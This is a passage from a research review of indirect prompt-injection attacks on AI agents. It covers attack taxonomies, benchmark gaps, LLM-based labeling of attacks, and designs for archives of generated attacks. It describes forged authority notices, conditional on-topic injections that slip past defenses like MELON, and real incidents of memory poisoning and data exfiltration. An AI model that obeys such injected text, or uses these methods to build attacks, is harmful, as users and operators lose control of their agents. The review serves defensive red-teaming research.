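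Hermon and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,168 cases to measure what defenses do to such sentences. They inserted questions with distinctive answers into documents, so the output showed whether the model had answered the question, handled it as part of the document or dropped it. Llama 3.3 70B avoided answering in only 47.8 percent of cases, but its fidelity, the share of cases in which it did not drop the text, was 96.5 percent. With SecAlign, the training method that failed against Rahman and Kim's reframed attacks, the same model avoided answering in 99.3 percent of cases, and its fidelity fell to 71.0 percent.

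A defender who trains only on an archive of attacks may reward a model for discarding any text phrased as a command, because attack success rate can't distinguish that model from one that handles hostile text correctly.

### What the attacker intends

The state modification, intended effect and task completion labels record what the injection is designed to cause. The agent's actual behavior goes into a separate record after the run. An attack meant to preserve the user's task keeps that label even if the agent fails at the task.

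Language models behave differently from run to run, so labeling attacks by outcome would move the same attack between cells. Weak agents would cause a more systematic error. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark built on AgentDojo, leaves out the Workspace suite because agents in a preliminary test completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9 percent of its cases. Labeling by outcome would count all those attacks as task disrupting, although most probably had no effect.

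Faults in a benchmark can have the same effect. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could complete the task, whatever the attacker intended.

T-MAP labels an attack by the sequence of tool calls it produces, so the same attack can get different labels in two runs. A label based on the attack's intent exists before the attack runs, so it also applies to attacks that the agent refuses. But the labeler has to infer that intent from the text, which is the source of errors in automatic labeling.

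### Which combinations the benchmarks test

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues labeled nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject and several built for one kind of attack, such as memory poisoning. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on visible, unencoded, unconditional attacks that come in one piece and don't alter the agent's memory. Larger benchmarks aren't necessarily much more varied, because their samples can be minor variations on a few scenarios.

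Testing all 512 combinations would be difficult, so they counted pairs. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs of dimensions, and each pair has four combinations of categories:

$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 36 \times 4 = 144.$$

The nine benchmarks together leave 19 of the 144 combinations (13.2 percent) untested. The gaps are concentrated among the less common categories, such as hidden, conditional or agent modifying. Of the 36 combinations of two less common categories, 15 (41.7 percent) are untested, compared with four of the other 108.

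Pairwise coverage is a weak test. A pair counts as covered if a single benchmark contains it, and six well-chosen attacks could cover all 144 pairs while leaving 506 of the 512 cells empty. Benchmarks can also cover every pair and still lack a combination of three properties. For example, they might include conditional on-topic attacks, on-topic attacks on content, and conditional attacks on content, but no attack with all three properties.

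According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most software failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. But NIST considers testing all pairs insufficient, and cites several studies in which testing combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Nobody seems to have checked whether language model failures follow the same pattern.

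The count of 19 is also uncertain because the researchers labeled some benchmarks coarsely. They labeled LLMail-Inject by its four scenarios, not attack by attack, so an entrant who wrote a conditional email may have filled a gap that the analysis still counts. AgentDojo and the competition dataset IPIArena don't specify whether the system trusts the injected content, so neither could count toward any pair that includes the source label.

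### Rules for some labels, a judge for the rest

The researchers then automated the labeling. Their program first checks whether a case contains the information needed to label each dimension and skips any it can't determine. For instance, if the agent has no memory, the program doesn't label state modification.

Fixed rules assign two of the labels. An attack is labeled multi-payload if it is stored as a list of texts rather than a single text. The program determines interpretability from a note on the encoding or by trying to decode the text as Base64 or hexadecimal. This takes less compute than a classifier but covers less than the definition, which also depends on the reviewer's languages and technical background. For example, the program would label an instruction directly interpretable even if it were in a language the reviewer can't read.

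A language model labels up to six of the remaining dimensions. Its instructions define each one, give an example per category and list decision rules. They tell the model to work out what the attacker adds to the user's request, then to separate the main objective from any supporting deception or claim of authority. To identify the main objective, the model therefore has to set aside the forged notice, which is what an archive for authority spoofing would most need to record.

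The program leaves out the source label because the researchers didn't assess which sources each system trusts. Automating the label would depend more on the operator stating which sources the system trusts than on a better classifier.

The program's test set has 1,049 cases that people had already labeled: 560 from AgentDojo's Workspace suite, 389 from its other three suites, 95 from IPIArena and five from Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of memory attacks. The 560 Workspace cases pair each of 14 attacker goals with each of 40 user tasks. The judge's rules for conditionality consider only the attack text, so on this dimension more than half of the test set is 14 cases repeated 40 times each.

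Four OpenAI models each served as judge. Labels for the two dimensions with fixed rules matched the human labels in every case, as expected. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna were generally better than the older GPT-5.4-mini at topic relation and task completion, especially in the Banking suite. All four identified state modification correctly in the five Trojan Hippo cases but differed on conditionality in those cases. Luna was about as accurate as Terra at roughly an eighth of the cost. It labeled all 1,049 cases for $0.91, so checking an archive's cells this way is affordable.

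The weaker dimensions compare the attack with the user's task, and the answer depends on how broadly one reads the task. The researchers treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, although both are travel. They suggest that companies define such boundaries for their own applications.

### Four disagreements

The researchers reproduce four cases in which a judge disagreed with the human label.

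| Dimension | The case | Judge's label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic relation | The user wants to pay a bill, and the attacker requests a separate transfer that reveals which music service the user subscribes to | On-topic | Off-topic |
| Intended effect | The user wants to pay the same bill, and the attacker requests the largest possible transfer to another account | Content-only | Tool-selection |
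| Task completion | The user wants the guest list of an event, and the attacker wants an email forwarded | Disrupting | Preserving |
| Conditionality | The attacker makes a cancellation depend on the result of a sum that is already known | Conditional | Unconditional |

The third is clearly a mistake, because the attacker didn't ask the agent to withhold the guest list. The first is a mistake under the researchers' rules, which don't count a shared payment tool as a shared topic.

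The other two are closer to disputes about convention. In the first, the researchers suggest that the largest possible transfer might require an extra action, because the agent would have to look up the balance. They offer this only as a possible explanation, so the reason for the human label seems to be unrecorded. In the last case, the attacker wrote a condition, but the judge's rules exclude conditions whose outcome the text has already settled. The researchers acknowledge that the label would change under another convention.

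These cases suggest that part of the measured error comes from the definitions. The paper doesn't report how often two people gave the same case the same label, so it is hard to know how accurate a judge could be. Evidence from a different task suggests a limit well below perfect agreement. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), which studies how language models' reasoning fails, found that raters agreed closely on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.854 to 0.932. On a question that required interpretation, two native speakers working from a short definition reached 0.659.

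According to the same study, two raters can disagree about individual items and still produce similar totals. Automatic labels may therefore describe a whole benchmark fairly well but be less reliable for individual attacks, and an archive with one attack per cell depends on those individual labels.

### Writing attacks to fill the gaps

Researchers can also use the taxonomy to prompt a language model to write missing kinds of attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite with a randomly drawn attacker goal. They had GPT-5.6-Terra rewrite each case to be conditional, on-topic and content-only at once. The labeling program accepted 35 of the 40 variants (87.5 percent) at the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

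This is a prescribed target followed by a measured label, the combination that QDAIF used for poems. Each case cost about two cents to write.

They ran the 40 original and the 40 new cases on an agent built with GPT-5.6-Luna, without a defense and with four kinds:

- CaMeL keeps trusted planning apart from untrusted data and enforces security policies on tool calls.
- MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked and compares its behavior.
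- A small DeBERTa classifier detects injections.
- PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions.

None of the 40 original attacks succeeded, with or without a defense. The table gives the success rates of the new attacks and the rates for a second agent built on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defense | GPT-5.6-Luna | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 25% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 2.5% |
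| MELON | 20% | 20% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 5% |

Without a defense, Llama's rate on the original cases was 5 percent. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 0 to 45 percent. In a separate test, SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model had a rate of 0 percent on the original cases and 17.5 percent on the new ones.

The taxonomy predicts MELON's result. If an attack's condition refers to the user's request, masking the request leaves the attack inactive in the second run, so comparing the two runs does not detect it.

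The DeBERTa classifier and PromptArmor did equally well on the Luna agent by attack success rate, but the agent completed 90 percent of the user tasks with PromptArmor and 40 percent with the classifier. With CaMeL, which stopped all but one attack, it completed 27.5 percent.

### What 40 cases can show

Each figure comes from one run of 40 cases, so one case changes a figure by 2.5 points. The rise from no successes to seven on the Luna agent is unlikely to be chance, because a gap that large would appear about 1 percent of the time if the two sets were equally hard. The evidence that the defenses differ is weaker. The gap between seven successes without a defense and one with CaMeL would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time, and MELON and the undefended agent differ by one case.

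Single runs also understate what a persistent attacker can do. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the average success rate of five AgentDojo-style attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 57 to 80 percent when CAISI tried each one 25 times. The original cases may also be less harmless than their zero success rate suggests. In the same Workspace suite, attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest standard attack.

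A change of wording can therefore produce a larger jump than the one the taxonomy produced. The experiment does show that a defense can stop every attack in a sample of standard cases and still fail on a kind of attack the sample lacks. It doesn't show how common such failures are outside an office assistant. The researchers also chose properties that Workspace could support without changes, which left out memory, trusted sources and hidden delivery.

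The comparison also does not show that the three properties caused the failures. GPT-5.6-Terra could change the user's task as well as the attack, which often required changing the attacker's goal and the test for success too. For example, an instruction to email every file in the user's cloud storage might become one to add a misleading sentence to the answer. BrowseSafe-Adapt found that goals of the second kind were much easier to achieve, so the new cases may succeed more often because their goals are easier. The researchers call their comparison descriptive for this reason.

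### When the labeler also checks the new cases

The model that wrote the variants and the judge program that accepted them used the same definitions and decision rules, and both relied on OpenAI models. The 87.5 percent acceptance rate therefore measures how often the two agreed, which equals the share of correct labels only if the judge made no mistakes.

Suppose the writer gets all three properties right in 80 percent of attempts, and the judge accepts all of those and 40 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, but they give an acceptance rate of 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.88, close to the observed rate. About 9 percent of the accepted cases (0.08/0.88) would then be mislabeled. Retrying rejected cases gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. The judge's decisions were also among the least reliable for topic relation and intended effect, two of the three requested properties.

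*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) encountered the same problem when Claude models both wrote and audited a set of prompts. Its discussion treats a clean audit as proof of consistency, not correctness. Models from three other companies each missed different planted errors, but together they caught them all. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), which generates test questions, assigns its crucial roles to models from different families to avoid this kind of circularity. Models from the same family may be biased as well as share blind spots, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several findings that language-model judges favor output from their own family.

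The simplest remedy for the attack-writing experiment is to have a person label the 40 accepted variants without seeing the requested categories, which would take an afternoon. Mislabeled variants wouldn't undo the finding that the new attacks got past defenses, but they would weaken the claim that the attacks belong to the untested kind.

Separating the three properties requires variants that each change one label of the original. The paper gives example variants for eight of the nine dimensions, all based on a single Workspace case and most written by GPT-5.6-Terra, but it does not report running any of them.

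## Comparing the schemes and designing an archive

None of the schemes covered so far uses all five candidate axes. In the table, "part" means a scheme mixes the property with others, and "fixed" means every attack has the same value.

| Scheme | Channel | Placement | Authority | Goal | Framing | Source of the labels | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | No | No | Part | Part | Part | Cell chosen before writing | Llama Guard, risk category only |
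| QDRT | No | No | Part | Part | Part | Language models | Second model, style only |
| T-MAP | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | Cell chosen before writing | None |
| PI-Hunter | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Type of tool, for channel | Not needed for channel |
| BrowseSafe++ | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Language models | No human labels reported |
| LLMail-Inject families | Fixed | No | Part | By scenario | Part | GPT-5.4 | Clusters of similar texts |
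| *The Framing Gap* | Fixed | Part | Part | Fixed | Part | Researchers' design | Not applicable |
| Nine dimensions | No | Part | No | Part | No | Rules and a language model | 1,049 human-labeled cases |

The taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis would add a row with only claimed authority and framing.

The schemes cover claimed authority least well. Six of the eight touch on it, but each combines it with another attribute, so none can be used to test whether posing as the operator works better than posing as the user. The nine-dimension taxonomy by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, which was checked most thoroughly against human labels, leaves it out.

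Most of the schemes separate the attacker's goal from the technique used in the text to pursue it. They also share the problem that some attacks fit several categories on one axis.

### Two component schemes

Preamble, a company that develops guardrails for AI systems, has published two more schemes. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) sorts attacks by delivery vector, modality and propagation. Delivery vector separates direct from indirect injections, modality covers payloads such as text in images or code, and propagation covers attacks that modify themselves or spread between agents. Of the five axes, this scheme covers only delivery channel, and it does so inconsistently, because its indirect branch lists media, such as web pages and documents, while its direct branch lists techniques, such as openly overriding instructions.

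*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an attack into seven components so that analysts can compare attacks and testers can change one part at a time. The table applies the components to an email containing a visible forged operator notice.

| Component | What it records | The forged notice |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The harmless-looking content that transports the attack | An ordinary project email |
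| Delivery vector | Direct or indirect, with the medium in a separate field | Indirect, by email |
| Concealment | How the text escapes notice by people, filters or the model | None |
| Context-break | How the text ends the trusted task and starts a new one | The forged notice |
| Privilege escalation | Whether the text defeats refusals or misuses permissions the agent already has | Misuse of permission to send email |
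| Payload | The attacker's objectives, in order | Find the project files, then send them |
| Return channel | How the results reach the attacker | Email |

The carrier has to be relevant enough for the agent to retrieve it. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, one long email repeated the instructions under many topic headings so that more queries would retrieve it. Test environments that always put the injected text in front of the agent measure success only after retrieval. If a real assistant retrieved the carrier for one query in four, an attack with a 40 percent success rate in the archive would succeed on about 10 percent of queries.

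McHugh's scheme also has no separate component for claimed authority. It counts a forged system tag as a context-break, along with fake task endings and changes of language, but one worked example counts a claim that the session is authorized as privilege escalation. The labels therefore partly record how a text claims authority, but not whom it claims to speak for.

McHugh has not tested the labels, and lists automatic labeling and success rates by component as next steps. The evidence that structured labels help comes from another group's taxonomy. Adding it to the prompt raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9 to 78.0 percent, but McHugh acknowledges that this doesn't validate the seven components.

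### Text alone or text in context

The main conflict between the schemes is over what they classify. Suppose a user asks the email assistant for a summary of the inbox, which contains three hostile emails:

- a forged operator notice that asks for the project files
- the same notice asking for a payment
- a plain request for the project files

Damianakis and Psounis would group the two notices because they are constructed the same way. McHugh would keep all three emails apart, since any two differ in payload or context-break. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues would give all three the same nine labels, because each adds an unrelated action and leaves the summary intact. If the user had asked the assistant to pay an invoice, the payment email's labels could change.

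Each grouping suits a different defense. A filter that reads incoming text needs examples of each construction. A rule that limits the agent's actions needs examples of attacks that stay within the user's task, and construction labels alone don't show whether an archive contains such attacks.

In an archive search, the attacker model can change the text and where it appears, but the user's task varies from run to run. It therefore seems best to use properties of the text and its delivery as the archive's axes, try each attack on several user tasks, and store the task-dependent labels with each run. But if every attack is tested on three tasks, the same budget covers only a third as many attacks.

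### Alignment with quality

Researchers mostly choose descriptors by hand for each task. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) calls the choice crucial, because the descriptor determines what counts as new and therefore where the search goes. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (2015) found that the performance of quality-diversity algorithms depends on how well the descriptor's axes align with quality.

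*Quality Diversity*, which builds on that study, gives two signs of an aligned axis. Solutions with the same value on the axis have similar quality, and the best quality in neighboring cells is similar. Final position in a maze shows both signs because it determines the robot's distance to the exit.

Framing lacks the first sign, at least for Rahman and Kim's reframings, whose success depended heavily on wording. Identity looks weak on the second sign, because its only natural order is the instruction hierarchy, and forged user messages sometimes worked better than forged system messages. The means of claiming authority is a better candidate, because the target's own chat markers worked best on every model that Zhan and colleagues tested.

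An unaligned axis can still be useful. Pugh, Soros and Stanley note that most published searches use unaligned axes because those usually describe the variety people want. They run two grids at once. Each round takes equal numbers of parents from both grids, and every new solution competes separately in the two, so it may enter one, both or neither. An attack search could likewise combine the grid a defender wants to read with a small grid for the means of claiming authority.

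Attacker goal seems the easiest axis to leave out of the main grid. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues divide the work among their attacker models by style, because they think it is usually easier to apply one style to many risk categories. They report no measurement of this, but it fits Damianakis and Psounis's reason for leaving out the goal.

### Fixing the number of cells first

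Every added axis multiplies the number of cells. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) measured the effect using a robot in a maze. They described its path by 2, 10 or 20 numbers and gave each search 200,000 evaluations.

| Axes | Cells in the grid | Share filled | Cells filled, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
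| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 3,600 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 5,300 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 5,200 |

The grid grew about 200-fold, but the number of filled cells rose by less than half, so a coverage of 0.5 percent reflects the size of the grid more than the performance of the search.

Their alternative, CVT-MAP-Elites, lets the experimenter set the number of cells, however many axes there are. Before the search, a program picks many random points in the space of possible descriptors and clusters them into that many groups. The center of each group defines a cell. A new solution goes to the cell with the nearest center and competes with any solution already there. With 5,000 cells, the method filled 73 percent of them with 2 axes, 40 percent with 20 and 36 percent with 1,000.

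Large grids can also produce worse solutions. In a second task, a six-legged robot had to walk as fast as possible. With the ordinary grid, the median speed of the best solution fell from 0.47 meters per second with 6 axes to 0.21 with 12 and 0.16 with 24. With CVT-MAP-Elites it stayed between 0.44 and 0.47. Vassiliades and colleagues explain that solutions in a huge grid rarely compete with each other, so weak ones survive and keep producing offspring.

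Very small archives did badly too. In the maze, the best solutions from five-cell archives were worse than those from archives of any other size. In the walking task, the best solutions from archives with 100,000 cells were slower than those from archives with 10,000 or fewer, but a ten-cell archive did worst when the robot lost a leg.

CVT-MAP-Elites is a poor fit for attack categories because it needs a distance between descriptors, and categories such as "email" and "web page" have no numerical distance between them. Vassiliades and colleagues also warn that it is probably not the best choice where many combinations of descriptor values are impossible. But its order of decisions still works for attacks, because a designer can work out how many cells the budget allows before choosing the axes.

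### An archive for 18,000 attempts

Suppose a defender can afford 18,000 attempts, each an agent run with one attack. The full design has five channels, five claimed authorities, six goals, four placements and six framings:

$$5 \times 5 \times 6 \times 4 \times 6 = 3{,}600 \text{ cells.}$$

That leaves 5 attempts per cell. If 2 percent of attempts succeed, which is within the 0.5 to 4 percent that BrowseSafe++ found for unrefined injections, the average cell would have 0.1 successes. About 90 percent of cells would have none ($0.98^5 = 0.90$), so it would be hard to tell strong kinds of attack from weak ones. Even a kind of attack that succeeds 20 percent of the time would have no successes in about a third of its cells ($0.8^5 = 0.33$).

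A grid of channel by claimed authority has 25 cells. Each gets 720 attempts and can expect about 14 successes. In general, if a defender has $N$ attempts, a success rate of $p$ and wants at least $s$ expected successes per cell, the number of cells $t$ should satisfy

$$t \le \frac{Np}{s}.$$

For ten successes per cell, the archive can have at most 18,000 × 0.02 / 10 = 36 cells. At a success rate of 10 percent, the limit would be 180.

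The 2 percent rate is pessimistic for a search that improves its attacks, as BrowseSafe-Adapt did with up to 64 attempts per task. Such a search also works better with fewer cells, because 720 attempts per cell allow 11 sequences of 64, while 5 attempts don't allow even one. Using attacks from other cells as parents would help the large grid somewhat.

Some cells in the large grid are also impossible, since a result from a weather service, for example, has no subject line. Each impossible pair of channel and placement removes 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 cells, so five such pairs would limit coverage to 75 percent. The small grid avoids this if its designer defines the categories carefully. Text in a tool's output can't falsely claim to come from that tool, so the "tool" value should mean posing as a different tool.

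Many attempts per cell create a different problem, because the best result may be luck. Suppose a cell's 720 attempts test 72 attacks ten times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 2 percent. The chance that at least one attack succeeds two or more times is 69 percent, and the archive would record that attack's success rate as at least 20 percent. Rerunning each cell's best attack 100 times would expose most of these lucky results. The reruns would take 2,500 attempts in total and leave 620 per cell for the search.

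### Recorded and classified labels

If a classifier labels each axis correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it labels all five axes correctly for $0.9^5$ = 59 percent of attacks, compared with $0.9^2$ = 81 percent for two axes. Errors probably aren't independent, since a confusing text can cause mistakes on several axes at once. That would raise the 59 percent, but never above 90.

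The test program already knows some of the labels, so no classifier is needed for them.

| Axis | How the program gets the label | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery channel | It inserts the text into the email or page | Almost nothing |
| Placement | It chooses the slot for the text | Text in the body can imitate a footer |
| Attacker goal | It chooses the test for success | The text may ask for something else |
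| Claimed authority | A classifier reads the text | Wrong or ambiguous labels |
| Framing | A classifier reads the text | Wrong or ambiguous labels |

The goal label is certain only when the attack succeeds, because the success test then shows that the agent did what the goal required. A failed attack may have had a different goal, so its label is still only the prescribed one.

With three recorded axes, the full grid puts 81 percent of attacks in the right cell, and the channel-by-authority grid puts 90 percent. Recording those labels improves the full grid's accuracy as much as cutting it to two classified axes would.

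The labeling program by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues also treats the supplied placement as authoritative. It says the judge must treat the attacker's text as evidence of what the attacker wants, and never as proof that the events or results it describes are real. This instruction would also be useful for classifying authority, because a classifier for forged notices has to report what a notice claims without treating it as true.

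### How wrong labels fill empty cells

Wrong labels don't just move attacks around. They can also make an archive look complete when it isn't.

Suppose the attacker model never manages to write a text that poses as the agent's own reasoning. The five cells for that claim should stay empty, so coverage should be 20 out of 25, or 80 percent. Each channel gets 3,600 attempts. If the classifier mislabels one text in ten and spreads its errors evenly over the four wrong values, it will put about 90 texts per channel (3,600 × 0.025) in the cell that should be empty, and measured coverage will be 100 percent.

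Counting only cells with a successful attack hardly helps. If each of 90 texts has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one does ($1 - 0.98^{90}$). The error also lasts, because a weaker, correctly labeled attack can't replace a stronger mislabeled one.

Requiring a second classifier to agree would cut the 90 texts to about 2, if the two classifiers made independent errors, but those texts would still fill the cell 89 percent of the time. Requiring both agreement and a successful attack reduces that chance to about 4 percent. The true figure would probably be higher, because two language models are likely to share some mistakes.

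People can do the rest of the checking, because the five best attacks in each of 25 cells add up to just 125 texts. A labeled sample would also show how often the classifier confuses each pair of values. If classification errors alone would put about 90 texts in a cell and the cell has 95, the cell should count as empty until someone finds a genuine example.

Storing more than one attack per cell would also help. One MAP-Elites variant in *Quality Diversity* adds a second slot to each cell and gives a weaker newcomer a 30 percent chance of entering it. In an attack archive, a weak but correctly labeled attack could remain there alongside a strong mislabeled one.

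### Two main axes, or every pair

A defender who gives up the full grid can still use channel and claimed authority as a smaller grid and store goal, placement and framing as tags on each attack. The search doesn't try to fill every combination of tags, but the defender can count them afterwards.

Another option is a separate grid for each pair of axes. Five axes form ten pairs, which gives ten grids of 20 to 36 cells each and 269 cells in total. As in the two-grid search by Pugh, Soros and Stanley, every attack competes in every grid, so each attempt counts ten times.

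The table compares these designs and one more, which adds the means of claiming authority as a third axis. That axis has the three values proposed earlier (prose, imitated format and the target's own markers). The last column assumes that the program records channel, placement and goal, and that a classifier gets each remaining label right 90 percent of the time.

| Design | Cells | Attempts per cell | Expected successes per cell | Attacks in the right cell |
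|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five axes | 3,600 | 5 | 0.1 | 81% |
| Channel and authority, rest as tags | 25 | 720 | 14 | 90% |
| Channel, authority and means | 75 | 240 | 5 | 81% |
| Ten grids, one per pair of axes | 269 | 500 to 900 | 10 to 18 | 81% to 100% |

The ten grids look best by these numbers, but one strong attack can fill a cell in all ten, so 269 full cells may hold far fewer than 269 distinct attacks. Like any test of pairs, the grids miss gaps that involve three properties. Ten grids would also be harder for a person to read than one.

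The channel-by-authority grid with tags therefore seems the better starting point, with pairs of tags used to check for gaps. The 75-cell design is worth trying if the success rate is 4 percent or higher, which would give it close to ten successes per cell.

### Attacks with several labels

An attacker might forge an operator notice and add that the user has already approved the request. The attack then invokes two authorities, so the archive needs a rule for classifying it.

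Storing the notice in every cell it fits inflates coverage. Five such notices, one per channel, would fill 10 of the 25 cells. Giving each notice half credit in each of its two cells avoids this, but coverage is then no longer a count of the kinds of attack.

A "mixed" category is more accurate, but it could absorb most of the archive if combinations are common, as they were in the résumé study. It adds five cells, which leaves 600 attempts per cell.

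The simplest rule that keeps the cells meaningful is to label each attack by the source it claims is making the request. A notice that claims to come from the operator and to have the user's approval goes in the operator cell, with the claimed approval stored as a tag. If the text attributes the request to two sources, the one higher in the instruction hierarchy could determine the cell. The rule is arbitrary in borderline cases, but two labelers can apply it the same way.

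McHugh allows several labels for each fragment of text and records multiple goals as an ordered list. That works for an incident report, which doesn't need to be placed in a cell. An archive can assign each attack to a cell by the goal that the success test checks, and store the full list of goals as a tag.

If the classifier outputs probabilities and no authority has a probability of at least, say, 60 percent, the program could send the attack to a person instead of filing it.

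### Six published attacks in the grid

Real incidents give a rough test of the two main axes. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe six attacks that researchers demonstrated on deployed systems.

| Attack | Where the text was | What it caused |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub agent | Issue in a public repository | Published data from private repositories |
| Claude skill | Invisible characters in an installed add-on | Ran the attacker's command |
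| macOS Terminal | Spreadsheet cell | Leaked data through network lookups |
| Claude computer use | Encoded command in a PDF | Ran a destructive command |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Document about Albert Einstein | Stored a hostile rule in memory |
| Devin, a coding agent | Two web pages, each with part of the attack | Exposed its files to the internet |

Three of the six arrived in documents and none by email or calendar. An archive with five channels, including separate ones for email and calendar entries but none for installed add-ons, would have no place for the skill attack. Merging email and calendar entries into one channel would free a channel for add-ons.

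None of the six descriptions mentions a forged system or operator notice, so all six attacks would appear to share the "no claim" value and fill at most four of the 25 cells. But some attacks may have included such a notice, because the descriptions don't reproduce the attackers' full texts. Even so, an archive built around authority spoofing needs a thoroughly searched "no claim" column.

The three document attacks would also compete for one cell, although one was encoded and the other two were conditional. Only one of the conditional attacks changed the agent's memory. Tags for encoding, conditions and memory would record these differences, but the cell would still hold just one attack unless it had several slots. The Devin attack fits a single channel only because both of its parts were on web pages.

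### Do the axes affect the defender?

Each attack archive in the first table uses a single set of axes, so none shows what a search with different axes would have found with the same budget. Mitra changed one axis between two studies, but the target models and the grader changed as well.

Comparing coverage or QD-scores wouldn't settle the question anyway. Vassiliades and colleagues reject both measures for comparing different sets of axes, because each depends on the axes and on how finely the experimenter divides them. An archive with 25 cells will nearly always have higher coverage than one with 3,600.

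They instead tested the archives in situations not used during the search. For the maze, they blocked openings to make 16 new versions, each with one remaining route to the goal. They then ran every solution from each archive in these versions, or a sample of 10,000 if the archive held more. Every set of axes, from 2 to 1,000 numbers, produced at least one robot that finished close to the goal in each version, so the choice of axes made little difference to the best solution.

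The choice of axes made more difference for the six-legged robot. After the robot lost a leg, 21 percent of the solutions in the ordinary grid with 6 axes still walked at least 0.2 meters per second, while none in the grids with 12 and 24 axes did. The 6 axes measured how long each foot touched the ground, and the others came straight from the controller's settings. With CVT-MAP-Elites and the same number of cells for each set, the gap was much smaller, at 13 percent against 7 to 11. The large grids probably caused most of the original gap, but the result weakly supports labels based on observed behavior over labels copied from a recipe.

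The evidence on defenders is also indirect, because Samvelyan and colleagues held out whole archives rather than individual cells. Resistance can spread to new kinds of attack, as it did to Impersonation in Guo and colleagues' model. However, SecAlign's resistance did not extend to Rahman and Kim's reframed attacks.

To test this directly, researchers could train one defender on attacks from all 25 cells of the grid and another on the same number of attacks from 20 cells. The five held-out cells would lie on a diagonal, with one in each channel and one for each claimed authority, so the second defender would still see every channel and every authority in other combinations. Detecting a difference between attack success rates of 10 and 20 percent in the held-out cells would take about 200 independent test attacks per defender, at the 5 percent significance level with an 80 percent chance of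 detection. Attacks that descend from the same parent aren't independent, so the real number would be higher.

If the two defenders did equally well on the held-out cells, a defender wouldn't need training examples for every combination of channel and authority. The researchers could then hold out every attack that poses as one authority, such as the operator, to test whether a defender needs any examples of that authority.

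The same setup could compare sets of axes. One archive would use channel and authority as its axes, and the other would use goal and framing. Both would get 18,000 attempts with the same attacker model, and each would supply the same number of attacks to train a copy of the same defender. The test attacks would have to come from another source, such as people who adapt their attacks to each defender, because attacks from either archive would favor the defender trained on that archive.
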